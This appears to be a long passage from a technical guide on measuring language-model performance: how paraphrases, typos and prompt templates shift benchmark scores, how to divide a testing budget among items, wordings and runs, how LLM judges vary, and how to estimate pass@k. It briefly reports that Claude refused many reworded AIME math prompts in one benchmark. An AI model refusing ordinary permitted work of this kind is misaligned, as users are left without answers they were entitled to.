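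In a smaller test of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, scores on the original wording differed from the average over five rewordings by about 0 to 8 points on a movie recommendation task. The differences were somewhat larger on GPQA, the difficult science questions.

### Larger tests of reworded questions

Lunardi and colleagues collected 264,761 paraphrases of nearly 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, including MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and ARC-Challenge (school science). They tested 34 models, mostly open-weight ones from 2024 or earlier, and always took each model's most likely answer. To simulate a reworded test, they randomly picked one of each question's six wordings. They repeated this 1,000 times and compared the results with the score on the original test.

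Most models did worse on the reworded tests. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models had an original-wording score above the middle half of their simulated scores, five were inside that range and one was below it. But the range is very narrow because MMLU has so many questions. If the variance between wordings of the same question averages 0.04, the simulated scores on about 14,000 questions have a standard deviation of √(0.04 / 14,000) ≈ 0.0017. A model could count as worse after losing only a few tenths of a percentage point.

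Rewording the questions seems to have lowered average scores only modestly. The 34 models averaged 54 percent on both the first and the fifth paraphrase. On the original questions, they averaged about 55 percent if every question counts equally and 59 percent if every benchmark does, so the average loss was probably between 1 and 5 points. Some of the models were only guessing, which would make the average loss smaller than the loss for capable models.

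Individual answers changed more often. Across the six wordings, models gave more than one answer to 15 to 30 percent of the questions. The models always gave their most likely answer, as at temperature 0, so some of these changes may reflect only small shifts in probability.

A model can also be consistent without being accurate. Among the models with up to 15 billion parameters, those that changed their answers least were often the least accurate, which Lunardi and colleagues found hard to explain. One likely reason is that some of them always picked the same option. Several unrelated models at the bottom of the table scored nearly the same on every benchmark, such as 25 percent on HellaSwag and 27 percent on OpenBookQA. A model that always answered "1" would get these scores. Among the larger models, the more accurate ones were also more consistent.

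Navarro Carranza found larger drops in accuracy on a much smaller test. Two models with 7 billion parameters answered about 300 questions each from ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, once in the original wording and once in a paraphrase. Accuracy fell by 6 to 10 points on the paraphrases. The largest drop was for Mistral-7B on ARC-Easy, from 84 to 74 percent. Most of the changed answers went from right to wrong, but some went from wrong to right.

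*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open-weight models on paraphrases and other changes to the prompt. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases. The word-level changes included extra spaces, split or merged words, and typing errors, with a 50 percent chance of an error in each word. Padding meant adding spaces, quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt. The table gives losses in percentage points, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

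| Model | Word-level changes | Padding | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.32 | 0.77 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 0.00 |

Each figure is the loss from the worst change of its kind, so the typical loss is smaller. Even the worst paraphrase lowered most models' scores by less than one point. The exception is GPT-5, which lost 5.66 points, though that figure may not apply to GPT-5 with more reasoning. Romanou and colleagues suggest that paraphrases written by a language model may be easy for other models because they use more standard language. If so, these results understate how much rewording by real people affects scores.

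They also found that a single change of any kind altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63 percent of cases. Lunardi and colleagues, by contrast, found that rankings barely moved. Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs in the same order on both tests minus the share in the opposite order, was above 0.9 on every benchmark, so at least 95 percent of pairs kept their order. The two results are compatible because the 34 models in the Lunardi study had average scores from 24 to 87 percent, and most pairs were too far apart to swap. Six models with similar scores can easily change places. The 63 percent also includes cases where only two models changed places and cases where the change was to spacing or punctuation.

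### Tests of newer models

Golsefid applied paraphrases and other changes to 100 grade-school math problems, making 4,473 test questions. The stronger of the four models tested, which included o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, handled paraphrases, typing errors and new formats well. All four did much worse when the prompt also contained conflicting instructions, such as an order to ignore part of the problem. Every model fell below 80 percent of its normal accuracy at some level of conflict. Failing on a conflicting instruction is different from failing on a paraphrase, because the instruction gives the model a reason to do something else.

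Other recent studies also change the text in ways that few users would. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 fixed transformations to AIME problems and tested eight models. The most advanced models of the time mostly kept their accuracy, except Claude, which refused to answer many of the altered prompts. Open-weight models lost up to 54 percent on average. A refusal counts as a failure in such a test, but it isn't evidence that the model couldn't solve the problem.

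*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that keyboard errors lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 14.7 percentage points in its thinking mode, where it reasons at length before answering. This was the largest loss among the frontier systems in the study. On clean text, the thinking and standard modes had nearly the same accuracy. The extra reasoning did not prevent this loss, but the result doesn't show how the model would handle a clear question in different words.

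*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to testing paraphrases. It paired logic problems about what is in front of or behind something else with logically equivalent versions. GPT-5 mini got 70 percent of the originals and 72 percent of the equivalent versions right, a difference that was not statistically significant. But it got both versions right in only 54.6 percent of pairs. It therefore solved only the original in about 15 percent of pairs and only the equivalent version in about 17 percent.

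The two averages nearly match even though the model solved only one version of the problem in a third of the pairs. Some of these differences could be due to chance. A model with a success rate of 0.7 on every problem would get exactly one of two identical problems right 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42 percent of the time. The tester would need to run each version several times to separate the effect of chance from the effect of wording.

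### Why reworded questions get different scores

Researchers disagree about why rewording changes scores. The model may have memorized the original wording, or it may be generally sensitive to phrasing. The paraphrases may be faulty, or the scoring may miss correct answers.

Scoring is the easiest of these to check. Hua, Tang and colleagues argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that scoring explains much of what earlier researchers took for models' sensitivity to wording. Many tests search the model's answer for an exact pattern, such as a single letter, and count anything else as wrong. Others don't have the model write an answer, but compare the probabilities it gives to the answer options and pick the most likely one. If the model would naturally have started with "The answer is", those probabilities may poorly predict the answer it would have written.

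Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 instruction templates. When they scored answers by comparing the probabilities of the options, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25 to 90 percent across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the model wrote out its answers and another language model judged whether they matched the answer key, the standard deviation fell to half a point. The rankings of the four open-weight models also became more stable, with the average correlation between the rankings from two templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

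On a set of math problems, a scoring program that recognized equivalent expressions gave results as stable as those from scoring with a language model. Scoring therefore has to accept correct answers in different forms, but doesn't require a language model.

This is good evidence that scoring caused many of the large swings between templates. It is weaker evidence about reworded questions, because Hua and colleagues changed the instructions, not the questions. Asking for a number instead of a letter changes the form of a correct answer, but rewording the shirt question does not.

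Some of the changes also remained when people scored the answers. Hua and colleagues had people check one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The model was either right every time or wrong every time on 73 percent of the questions overall, but on only 52 percent of the GPQA questions. They see this as evidence that templates have little effect on correctness. That is fair for average scores, but the model was not stable on individual questions, since its result changed on nearly half of the GPQA questions.

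Faulty paraphrases are harder to rule out. Romanou and colleagues report that 99.8 percent of their altered questions kept all the crucial information. A language model judged this on 2,400 examples and agreed with human experts 94 percent of the time on a smaller set. But those 2,400 examples contained only word-level changes, such as typing errors and missing words, and no paraphrases. The judge also checked only whether the answer was the same and the necessary information remained, so the "80 percent" version of the shirt question would pass.

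Lunardi and colleagues checked the quality of their paraphrases indirectly, by showing that models gave more distinct answers to a question as more paraphrases of it were included. But adding a paraphrase can never reduce the number of distinct answers, so bad paraphrases would pass this check too. Their instructions to the paraphraser, which included completing any sentence fragments, may also have damaged some questions. HellaSwag questions are unfinished passages for which the model has to choose the best ending, and completing a passage could change which ending fits. The researchers plan to add manual checks.

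If bad paraphrases cause the loss, people should also do worse on them, and unrelated models should tend to fail on the same ones. The loss should also shrink when an editor corrects the paraphrases by hand. Lin and colleagues found a small effect in their hand-edited test, and Navarro Carranza found a larger one in an automatic test. This difference fits the explanation, but the studies also used different models and questions.

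A model that memorized a question and its answer word for word during training should do better on the published wording than on a paraphrase. Lunardi and colleagues tested for this by comparing older benchmarks, which are more likely to be in the training text, with newer ones. More models lost accuracy on the older benchmarks when questions were reworded, but the correlation was only −0.33 across six benchmarks and was not statistically significant.

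A better test would use new questions. The tester would write six wordings of each, publish one at random, and keep the other five secret. Because the choice is random, models trained before publication should do equally well on the published and secret wordings, on average, no matter how sensitive they are to phrasing. If later models do better on the published wordings, they have probably memorized those wordings. The test could still miss some memorization, since a model that remembers the answer might recognize the question in other words, especially if the answer options are the same.

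If a model is generally sensitive to phrasing, its results should differ between carefully checked wordings even on questions it has never seen. The same wordings should lower its scores again when the tester repeats the runs, and the difference should remain under a generous scoring rule. There is no reason to expect the original wording to always score best. The gains and losses in Jo and Wilson's data fit this pattern, although they used mostly small models.

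Evaluators can control for luck by running the original wording a second time, as though it were another paraphrase. If the model's result changes on 10 percent of questions between the two runs of the original and on 12 percent between the original and a paraphrase, the rewording has added little variation.

These explanations can all be true at once, and the evidence doesn't show precisely how much each contributes. For most of the capable models in these studies, ordinary paraphrases seem to lower average accuracy by a few points at most. The largest effects come from formatting, typing errors or strict scoring. Changes on individual questions are more common, but few studies have used enough runs to show how many of those changes the wording causes.

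### Estimating the spread of scores from few answers

A score from one template may be unusually high or low, so some researchers recommend reporting a range of scores over many templates. Testing every template on every question takes many runs, since 100 templates and 2,000 questions make 200,000 combinations. PromptEval, which Polo and colleagues published in 2024, is meant to reduce the number of runs. Hua and colleagues describe it as estimating the distribution of a model's accuracy across prompts.

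A small sample of questions per template can be enough to estimate how much accuracy varies between templates. Suppose the tester tries each of the 100 templates on 20 questions chosen at random, for a total of 2,000 answers. If the average accuracy is 0.7, the score for one template has a standard error of about √(0.21 / 20) ≈ 0.10, which is too large to estimate that template's accuracy precisely. Suppose the 100 scores have a standard deviation of 0.13, and so a variance of 0.0169. About 0.0105 of that variance is due to chance. The remaining 0.0064 comes from real differences between templates, so their true accuracies have a standard deviation of about √0.0064 = 0.08.

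If the true accuracies follow a bell curve, about 90 percent of templates would score between 0.57 and 0.83 on the full test. The tester can estimate this range from 1 percent of the possible answers, but the estimate is rough. With 100 templates, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.11. The tester also doesn't know which templates score well.

The estimate becomes more precise if the tester knows roughly how hard each question is, for example from other models' results. A template that happened to get 20 hard questions then doesn't look worse than it is. One way to do this is to add a term to the formula for ability and difficulty:

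log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty + template effect

This assumes that a template helps or hurts by the same amount on every question, on this scale. The assumption can fail if, for instance, a template that forbids explanations hurts a little on factual questions but a lot on math problems.

The same formula doesn't work directly for paraphrases, because each paraphrase belongs to a single question. "Paraphrase 3" of one question has nothing in common with "paraphrase 3" of another, so they have no shared effect to estimate. Instead, the tester has to estimate how much accuracy varies between the wordings of each question.

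Some researchers prefer to report the worst result. Romanou and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Cao and colleagues, which argues that a model's performance on its worst prompts is more informative than its average. Reporting the worst result may suit a company that needs its product to work for every customer. But the lowest observed score tends to fall by chance as the tester tries more wordings, even if all of them are equally good. In the example above, a template with a true accuracy of 70 percent would get 10 or fewer of its 20 questions right about 5 percent of the time, so among 100 such templates, about five would score 50 percent or less. Before reporting the worst wording, the tester should check it again on new questions or with fresh runs.

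## Dividing a testing budget among questions, wordings and runs

A tester who can pay for 2,000 answers could ask 2,000 questions once each, ask 200 questions ten times each, or ask 200 questions once in each of ten instruction templates. One of these plans can easily have twice the error of another. The best choice depends on how much scores vary between questions, wordings and runs, and a small trial can give rough estimates of all three.

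### One error term for each source

Classical test theory puts everything that moves a score away from the true score into a single error term. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set out in a 1972 book, splits that term by source. Each source, such as the question, the wording or the run, is called a "facet". In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial for linguists who use language models to grade writing, Kishore (2026) describes the aim as finding out how far a score generalizes to other conditions the researcher considers equally acceptable.

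A generalizability study (G-study) varies the facets and estimates how much variance each adds. A decision study (D-study) then uses those estimates to predict the precision of tests not yet run.

If a model answers N items in each of V templates, with R runs per combination, each score is a sum:

score = overall average + item effect + template effect + item-by-template effect + luck of the run

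The item-by-template effect, called an interaction, covers cases like the earlier one of a template that hurts more on math problems than on factual questions. The variance of the test's mean score is

Var(mean) = item/N + template/V + item-by-template/(NV) + run/(NVR)

where each word stands for the variance from that source. Each variance is divided by the number of separate draws from its source. The test has N items, NV combinations of item and template, and NVR runs, but only V templates, however many items it has. Without the two template terms, this is the earlier formula for items and runs alone.

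### Four ways to spend the calls

Take invented variances of 0.10 for items, 0.002 for templates, 0.03 for the interaction and 0.08 for runs. They add up to 0.212, about right for a model that answers 70 percent of questions correctly. With 200 items, one template and ten runs, the variance of the mean is

0.10/200 + 0.002/1 + 0.03/200 + 0.08/2,000 = 0.00269

and the standard error is its square root, about 0.052. With ten templates and one run, the variance is 0.000755 and the standard error is about 0.027.

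The last column of the table covers a different kind of test, in which every item has its own paraphrases.

| Items × wordings × runs | Calls | Standard error, shared templates | Standard error, separate paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 × 1 × 1 | 200 | 0.055 | 0.032 |
| 200 × 1 × 10 | 2,000 | 0.052 | 0.026 |
| 200 × 10 × 1 | 2,000 | 0.027 | 0.024 |
| 2,000 × 1 × 1 | 2,000 | 0.046 | 0.010 |

When all the items share a template, using ten times as many runs hardly helps, and even adding 1,800 new items helps only a little. The template accounts for less than 1 percent of the variance of a single answer, but it shifts all the answers together, so its effect doesn't average out.

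Instead of asking every question in every template, the tester can divide the 200 items at random among ten templates, 20 to each, and run each item once. The template variance is still divided by ten. The standard error is then about 0.035, so 200 calls give a better estimate than 2,000 calls with a single template. *Efficient multiprompt evaluation of LLMs* reports that PromptEval, the method described earlier, can estimate the spread of MMLU scores over 100 templates with as many calls as two ordinary single-template tests.

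All this assumes that the tester wants to know how the model does across templates. A company that will use only one template can treat it as fixed. The template term then drops out, and adding items becomes the best use of the budget.

### When every question has its own wordings

Separate paraphrases change the answer because they share no template effect. This is the design that Jo and Wilson assume. The formula becomes

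Var(mean) = item/N + wording/(NV) + run/(NVR)

where "wording" is the variance among paraphrases of the same item, set at 0.03 in the last column of the table. Every term now shrinks as N grows. For a fixed number of calls, the standard error is lowest with one wording and one run per item, so new items help most. Ten paraphrases of each of 200 items are only slightly better than ten repeats.

Paraphrases become more useful if the tester cares only about those 200 items, because the item term drops out of the formula. The standard error is then 0.014 with ten repeats of one wording and 0.007 with ten wordings. But if one person or program wrote all the wordings, their common style acts like a shared template, which the formula doesn't account for.

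### Measured variances on MMLU

Messing applied generalizability theory to several kinds of test and called the approach "total evaluation error". The figures here come from the April 2026 version of the study. For MMLU, three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek Chat v3.1) answered 200 questions eight times for each combination of five prompt versions and three temperatures, making 72,000 calls in all.

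| Source of variance | Share of total |
|---|---|
| Differences between items within a subject category | 43.4% |
| Items that are harder for one model than another | 20.6% |
| Runs | 19.8% |
| Item-by-prompt interaction | 7.6% |
| Differences between subject categories | 6.2% |
| Prompts that suit one model better than another | 1.5% |
| Prompts, for all models alike | 0.5% |
| Differences between the models' averages | 0.5% |

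The term for questions is the largest, and the three terms that involve prompts add up to 9.6 percent. Messing concludes that a tester should add questions first, then add prompts when there are no more questions. In simulations with equal budgets, this plan had about half the error of the standard method, which asks each question once with one prompt. Running each question three times with one prompt wasted two thirds of the calls. Both single-prompt methods stopped improving once they had used all 200 questions.

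Prompts matter a lot to the plan even though their own share is only 0.5 percent, because the shares describe the variance of one answer, not of an average over 200. For a single model, the last two prompt effects in the table combine into the template term, which is about 2 percent of a total variance of 0.144, or 0.0029. With 200 items, one prompt and one run, the formula gives a standard error of about 0.060, and the template term causes about 80 percent of the variance of the test score. Three runs reduce the standard error only to 0.059, while three prompts with one run each reduce it to 0.039.

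This calculation pools the three models, and wording had little effect on two of them, so it probably overstates the problem for those two and understates it for the third.

Comparing models on the same prompts removes only the part of the error that shifts every model's score equally. In these data, about three quarters of the template variance came from prompts that suited one model better than another, and that part remains in the difference between two models' scores.

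### When another model scores the answers

Exact scoring works for multiple-choice questions, but not for deciding whether an answer is safe or well written. Testers often use a second language model, called a judge, for those decisions, and its verdicts also vary with its instructions and from run to run.

Messing studied this with AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons, an industry group with which Messing is affiliated. Three judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) classified 141 items as safe or unsafe, using five versions of the judging instructions at three temperatures, with eight runs of each combination. The 50,760 calls cost about $12.

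The interaction between items and judges was the largest source of variance, at 43.9 percent. The wording of the judging instructions and the temperature each contributed less than 5 percent. The judges mostly agreed on the overall rate of safe answers, 94 percent, but disagreed about which answers were unsafe. Calling one judge repeatedly can't reveal this disagreement, because that judge may make the same unusual decision every time.

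Using three judges and three sets of instructions without repeats cut the projected standard error by 49 percent, at nine times the cost of the usual single call per item. The full experiment cost 120 times as much as the usual method and reduced the error by only another 3 percent. Using one judge instead of averaging three raises the variance, but the paper inconsistently reports the increase as 55 percent in the main text and 106 percent in the supplement.

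The disagreement doesn't seem to come from including a weaker judge. On 24 of the safety items, the interaction accounted for 23.8 percent of the variance with the original three judges and 60.6 percent with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The sample is small, but it doesn't support the idea that better judges will agree.

The form of the verdict also affects how much of the variance comes from the judges. When the same three judges rated the conservatism of political answers from 1 to 5, differences between answers within a topic made up 72.4 percent of the variance. When they had to choose the more conservative of two answers, this share fell to 13.1 percent, and judge effects rose to about half of the variance. Claude Haiku chose the first answer 5 to 15 percent of the time, GPT-4o 22 to 34 percent and Gemini 55 to 71 percent. The average of the three, 34 percent, describes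 none of them well, so a tester whose judges differ this much should look for the cause before averaging.

Averaging judges' verdicts can improve accuracy. Messing tested this on 50 answers about state institutions that nine people had also judged. Pipelines with one judge, one prompt and one temperature matched the human majority 77.7 percent of the time on average, and averaging over judges and temperatures raised this to 80 percent. The judges were also more likely to be wrong where they disagreed. They matched the human majority on every item in the third with the most stable verdicts, but on only 54.6 percent of items in the least stable third.

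Song, Lee and Jiao (2025) had already used the method for essay grading in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, which compared two human raters with seven AI raters on the writing of 30 people. Kishore uses simulated grades to show how agreement between repeated runs can mislead. Five runs with the same judge and instructions agreed closely, with a coefficient of about 0.93. But the reliability of one such grade was 0.74 when other judges and instructions were counted as sources of error. Five runs raised it to 0.78, while four calls divided between two judges and two sets of instructions raised it to 0.88.

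Kishore also built a bias toward longer answers into all the judges. Neither the reliability statistics nor the usual measures of agreement with human graders revealed it. It appeared only when Kishore compared the gap between model and human grades with the length of each answer.

Even when the judges and items are fixed, the tester can divide the repeated calls unevenly among the answers. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, give more calls to answers whose scores vary more, estimating the variances as they go. Suppose one answer's scores have a variance of 1, nine others have a variance of 0.1, and the budget is 190 calls. With 19 calls each, the noisiest answer has a standard error of 0.23. Giving it 100 calls and the others ten each makes every standard error 0.10. On two collections of judged answers, Saha and colleagues' method had a much lower worst-case error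 than equal shares.

### Why more questions can make an interval worse

A confidence interval that leaves out a source of variance becomes less trustworthy as the test gets longer. In the invented example with one shared template, the usual method divides the spread of the item scores by √N. This misses the template effect because it moves every item's score in the same direction. As N grows, the interval shrinks toward zero width around a score that is typically wrong by √0.002, or about 4.5 percentage points.

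| Items | Half-width of the usual 95% interval | How often it contains the average over templates |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.064 | 75% |
| 2,000 | 0.020 | 34% |
| 20,000 | 0.006 | 11% |

Messing found the same pattern in a simulation where the prompt, the judge and the temperature all affected the score. The usual 95 percent interval contained the true value 45 percent of the time with 20 items and 5 percent of the time with 2,000. Including several prompts raised this to about 52 percent, adding several judges raised it to about 84 percent, and adding several temperatures raised it to roughly the intended 95 percent. Messing made the three effects similar in size so that each step would be visible, which means the simulation shows how the problem works but doesn't measure how severe it usually is.

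In the real data, the usual 95 percent interval contained the average over all settings 93 percent of the time on MMLU, 80 percent on the safety benchmark and 49 percent for the ratings of conservatism.

### Small shares and large effects

Messing's small shares for wording seem to conflict with the abstract of *Brittlebench*, in which Romanou and colleagues report that prompt changes can account for up to half of a model's performance variance. Much of the gap arises because the two studies use different numerators and denominators to calculate these shares.

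Romanou and colleagues split the variance into the stable difference between easy and hard items and all changes between right and wrong on the same item. They ran each version once, so the second part includes run-to-run variation, and they call it an upper bound on the effect of changing the version. Dividing Messing's MMLU variances the same way combines the run term with all the prompt terms and gives about 30 percent instead of 9.6 percent. Two thirds of that 30 percent is run-to-run variation.

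The two studies also changed the prompts in different ways. Messing used five prompts, most of them paraphrases written by a language model, and considers the result a lower bound on sensitivity to wording. Romanou and colleagues included typing errors and padding, which did more damage than paraphrases to most of their models, some of which were small. Their "up to half" is for the most affected model, while Messing's shares are averages over three models.

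The 76-point figure from Sclar and colleagues is a gap between two scores, so it can't be compared with a percentage of variance. Even a small share of variance can mean a difference of several points. Messing's template variance of 0.0029 for a single model corresponds to a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points between prompts.

Some studies break down the variation in something other than test scores. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 models rate transcripts of math lessons, and measured the gap between each rating and how much the teacher's students learned. The choice of model and prompt explained only 15 percent of the variation in this error. This means that the models tended to go wrong on the same lessons, so switching models or rewriting the prompt would fix little. It doesn't mean that wording barely affected the ratings.

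### Running a pilot

A tester can use a pilot to find the largest source of variance before paying for the full test. For this, Messing suggests at least 30 items, two wordings and three runs, which is 180 calls and costs less than a dollar. Usable estimates need at least three wordings and five runs. Kishore recommends six to ten wordings, with two experts checking that they are equivalent. The steps below use 30 items, six shared templates and five runs, or 900 calls.

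1. Decide what the final score should describe: one template or many, these items or all similar ones, one judge or any competent judge. Vary only what the claim is meant to cover.
2. Choose the 30 items at random from those available, and run every item in every template five times, at one temperature and in fresh contexts.
3. For each combination of item and template, calculate share correct × (1 − share correct) × 5/4. The average over all 180 combinations is the run variance. Say it is 0.08.
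4. From each combination's share, subtract the item's average and the template's average, then add the overall average. Square the results, add them up and divide by 29 × 5. If this gives 0.046, the interaction variance is 0.046 − 0.08/5 = 0.030.
5. Calculate the variance of the 30 item averages, dividing by 29, and subtract 0.046/6. If the variance is 0.108, the item variance is about 0.100.
6. Calculate the variance of the six template averages, dividing by 5, and subtract 0.046/30. If the variance is 0.0035, the template variance is about 0.002. Treat any negative estimate as zero.
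7. Put the four variances into the formula for every design the budget allows, and choose the one with the smallest standard error.

The pilot needs repeated runs even if the final test won't have any. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* explains that with only one answer per combination, a lasting interaction can't be distinguished from chance variation. If a judge scores the answers, the pilot should have at least two judges score some of them.

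The template variance is the least certain of the four estimates because it depends on so few templates. With three templates, its 95 percent interval runs from about a quarter of the estimate to 40 times the estimate. With ten, it runs from about half to 3.3 times. Messing tested a pilot by taking 30 items and three wordings from the larger study of political answers. The pilot ranked the sources of variance correctly, but it underestimated the variance of the final score by 25.5 percent for ratings and was within 5.8 percent for choices between two answers. Since the pilot data were part of the full data, a separate pilot might be less accurate.

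A tester should therefore repeat step 7 with the template variance set several times higher, and choose a design that does reasonably well at both values. In the final test, an interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate is too narrow if there are only a few templates. If template differences cause most of the error, the multiplier should be about 2.3 with ten templates and 4.3 with three.

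## Succeeding at least once and succeeding every time

Two models with the same average success rate can behave very differently, however precisely a better design estimates that average. Suppose model A has a success rate of 0.5 on every item, while model B always solves half of the items and never solves the rest. A tester can see the difference only by looking at several runs of the same item together.

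| | Average score | At least one success in 10 runs | Success in all 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Model B | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Model A has a probability of 0.5^10, about 0.001, of failing an item ten times in a row, and the same probability of succeeding all ten times. Model B gets the same result on an item every time, so running it nine more times adds no information.

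The probability that at least one of k runs succeeds is pass@k. The probability that all k succeed is all-k success, often written pass^k. For an item with success rate p and independent runs,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

all-k success = p^k

The tester must calculate these for each item and then average them. Putting model B's average of 0.5 into the first formula would give a pass@10 of 99.9 percent, twice the true figure.

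With two runs, the gap between the measures is 2p(1 − p). This is the probability that one run succeeds and the other fails, and it equals twice the within-item variance. All of model A's variance is within items, while all of model B's is between items.

The right measure depends on what happens to a wrong answer. A programmer with good automated tests can have a model write ten programs and keep one that passes, so pass@10 measures how often the programmer gets a working program. An airline whose software agent issues refunds can't discard failed runs this way, because each run serves a different customer. Pass@k is also a poor guide to practical use when nobody can tell which of the k answers is right.

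Pass@k came from research on code generation, where tests can check the answers. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) cites Kulal and colleagues (2019) and Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) for the definition. The OpenAI paper also supplied the usual estimator. All-k success (pass^k) came later, with τ-bench (2024), a simulation of customer service in which an agent talks to customers and changes their bookings. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes pass@k as measuring best-case capability and pass^k as measuring strict consistency.

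### Estimating both from the same runs

Say a model gets an item right in 3 of 10 runs, and the tester wants to know pass@5. Putting the observed share into the formula gives 1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 0.83, but this method underestimates pass@5 on average. If the true rate is 0.3, the true pass@5 is 0.83, but estimates from many sets of ten runs would average 0.76. Pass@5 rises more steeply at low success rates, so an unlucky set lowers the estimate more than a lucky set raises it.

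The standard estimators avoid this error. With c successes in n runs,

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

estimated all-k success = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten runs. The seven failures can fill a group of five in 21 ways, so the other 231 groups contain at least one success, and the estimate is 231/252 ≈ 0.92. Each group of five is a fair sample of five attempts, so the share of groups with a success is right on average.

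The estimate of all-5 success is 0 because only three of the ten runs succeeded. The same runs give a pass@2 of 1 − 21/45 ≈ 0.53 and an all-2 success of 3/45 ≈ 0.07.

The estimate of 0.92 is imprecise for this item, even though the estimator is right on average. A true success rate of 0.15 or 0.5 could easily produce three successes in ten, and the corresponding values of pass@5 are 0.56 and 0.97. The estimates become useful when the tester averages them over many items. In the earlier test of four items with 5, 4, 1 and 0 correct answers out of five, pass@2 averages 0.6 and all-2 success averages 0.4, compared with a mean score of 0.5.

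The formulas need at least k runs per item. With exactly k, each item's pass@k estimate can only be 0 or 1, so testers usually collect more.

### What a string of failures rules out

If all n runs of an item fail, the estimated pass@k is 0 for every k up to n. The true rate may still be above zero. To find how far above, the tester can look for the rate at which n straight failures would happen only 5 percent of the time:

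(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For a large n, the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Runs, all failures | Exact upper bound on the success rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% |

This is an upper limit at 95 percent confidence, and it works the same way for failures after a string of successes.

The bound is less reassuring if someone plans to make many more attempts. After 100 failures, a success rate of 2.95 percent is still possible, and at that rate another 100 runs would include at least one success 95 percent of the time. A tester who wants to show that a model would probably fail all of 1,000 attempts therefore needs far more than 1,000 runs.

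Pooling items doesn't solve this. If a model fails all 100 runs on each of 30 items, the 3,000 failures limit its average success rate to about 0.1 percent, but its rate on a single item could still be nearly 3 percent.

### How success grows with more attempts

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown and colleagues had models attempt math and coding problems many times each. They found that pass@k followed a fairly regular curve:

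−log(pass@k) ≈ a × k^(−b)

Here pass@k is the average over all the problems, and a and b are constants for a given model and benchmark. A curve of this form is called a power law. With b = 0.5, making four times as many attempts halves the logarithm of pass@k. A model that scores 20 percent with one attempt would reach 45 percent with 4, 67 percent with 16, 82 percent with 64 and 90 percent with 256.

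Schaeffer and colleagues found this odd, because the chance that all k attempts at a single item fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially, much faster than a power law. They checked this on 128 math problems with the Pythia models, a family of small open-weight models. Each problem did follow the exponential curve, and only the average across problems followed the slower power law.

They attribute this to large differences in success rate between items. If a test's success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average share of items still unsolved after k runs is 1/(k + 1), which is 10 percent after 9 runs and 1 percent after 99. An item with a rate of 0.5 would almost certainly be solved within the first ten runs. The items left after 99 runs mostly have rates of a few percent or less, and they determine how fast the average share solved rises with further runs.

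Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the average follows a power law with exponent b when the density of items with success rate p is proportional to p^(b − 1) near zero. Under mild conditions, the reverse is also true. When b is 1, the density is flat near zero, as in the evenly spread test. When b is 0.5, the density rises steeply toward zero, so there are many very hard items and progress is slower. If no item had a success rate below 0.1, the average would not follow a power law, and at most 0.003 percent of items would remain unsolved after 100 runs.

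The formula also implies that pass@k approaches 100 percent as k grows. If a model's success rate on some items is exactly zero, the curve must level off below 100 percent. A good fit up to k = 1,000 can't rule that out.

### Predicting many attempts from a few

The estimator for pass@k needs at least k runs on every item, so measuring pass@10,000 on 100 items would take a million runs. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) look for a way to estimate pass@k with fewer runs.

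The common shortcut is to estimate pass@k for small values of k, plot the logarithms and extend a straight line. Kazdan and colleagues object that the points all come from the same runs, so they aren't independent, and some are much noisier than others. The line may also have the wrong slope. If the failure rate is the sum of a large term that shrinks quickly and a small term that shrinks slowly, the first few dozen runs mainly reflect the large term, but the small term largely determines the failure rate after many more runs.

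They instead estimate how the items' success rates are distributed, assuming a beta distribution, which is a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. They choose the parameters that make the observed numbers of successes most likely, then average 1 − (1 − p)^k over the fitted curve. The table shows pass@k for three invented tests with the same average score.

| Attempts | Every item at 0.25 | Beta curve, α = 1, β = 3 | Beta curve, α = 0.5, β = 1.5 |
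|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 10 | 94% | 77% | 66% |
| 100 | 100% | 97% | 89% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 99.7% | 96% |

The last column has the most items with rates near zero. After 1,000 attempts, about 4 percent of its items are still unsolved, compared with 0.3 percent in the column before it, so the forecast depends heavily on how accurately the curve fits rates near zero.

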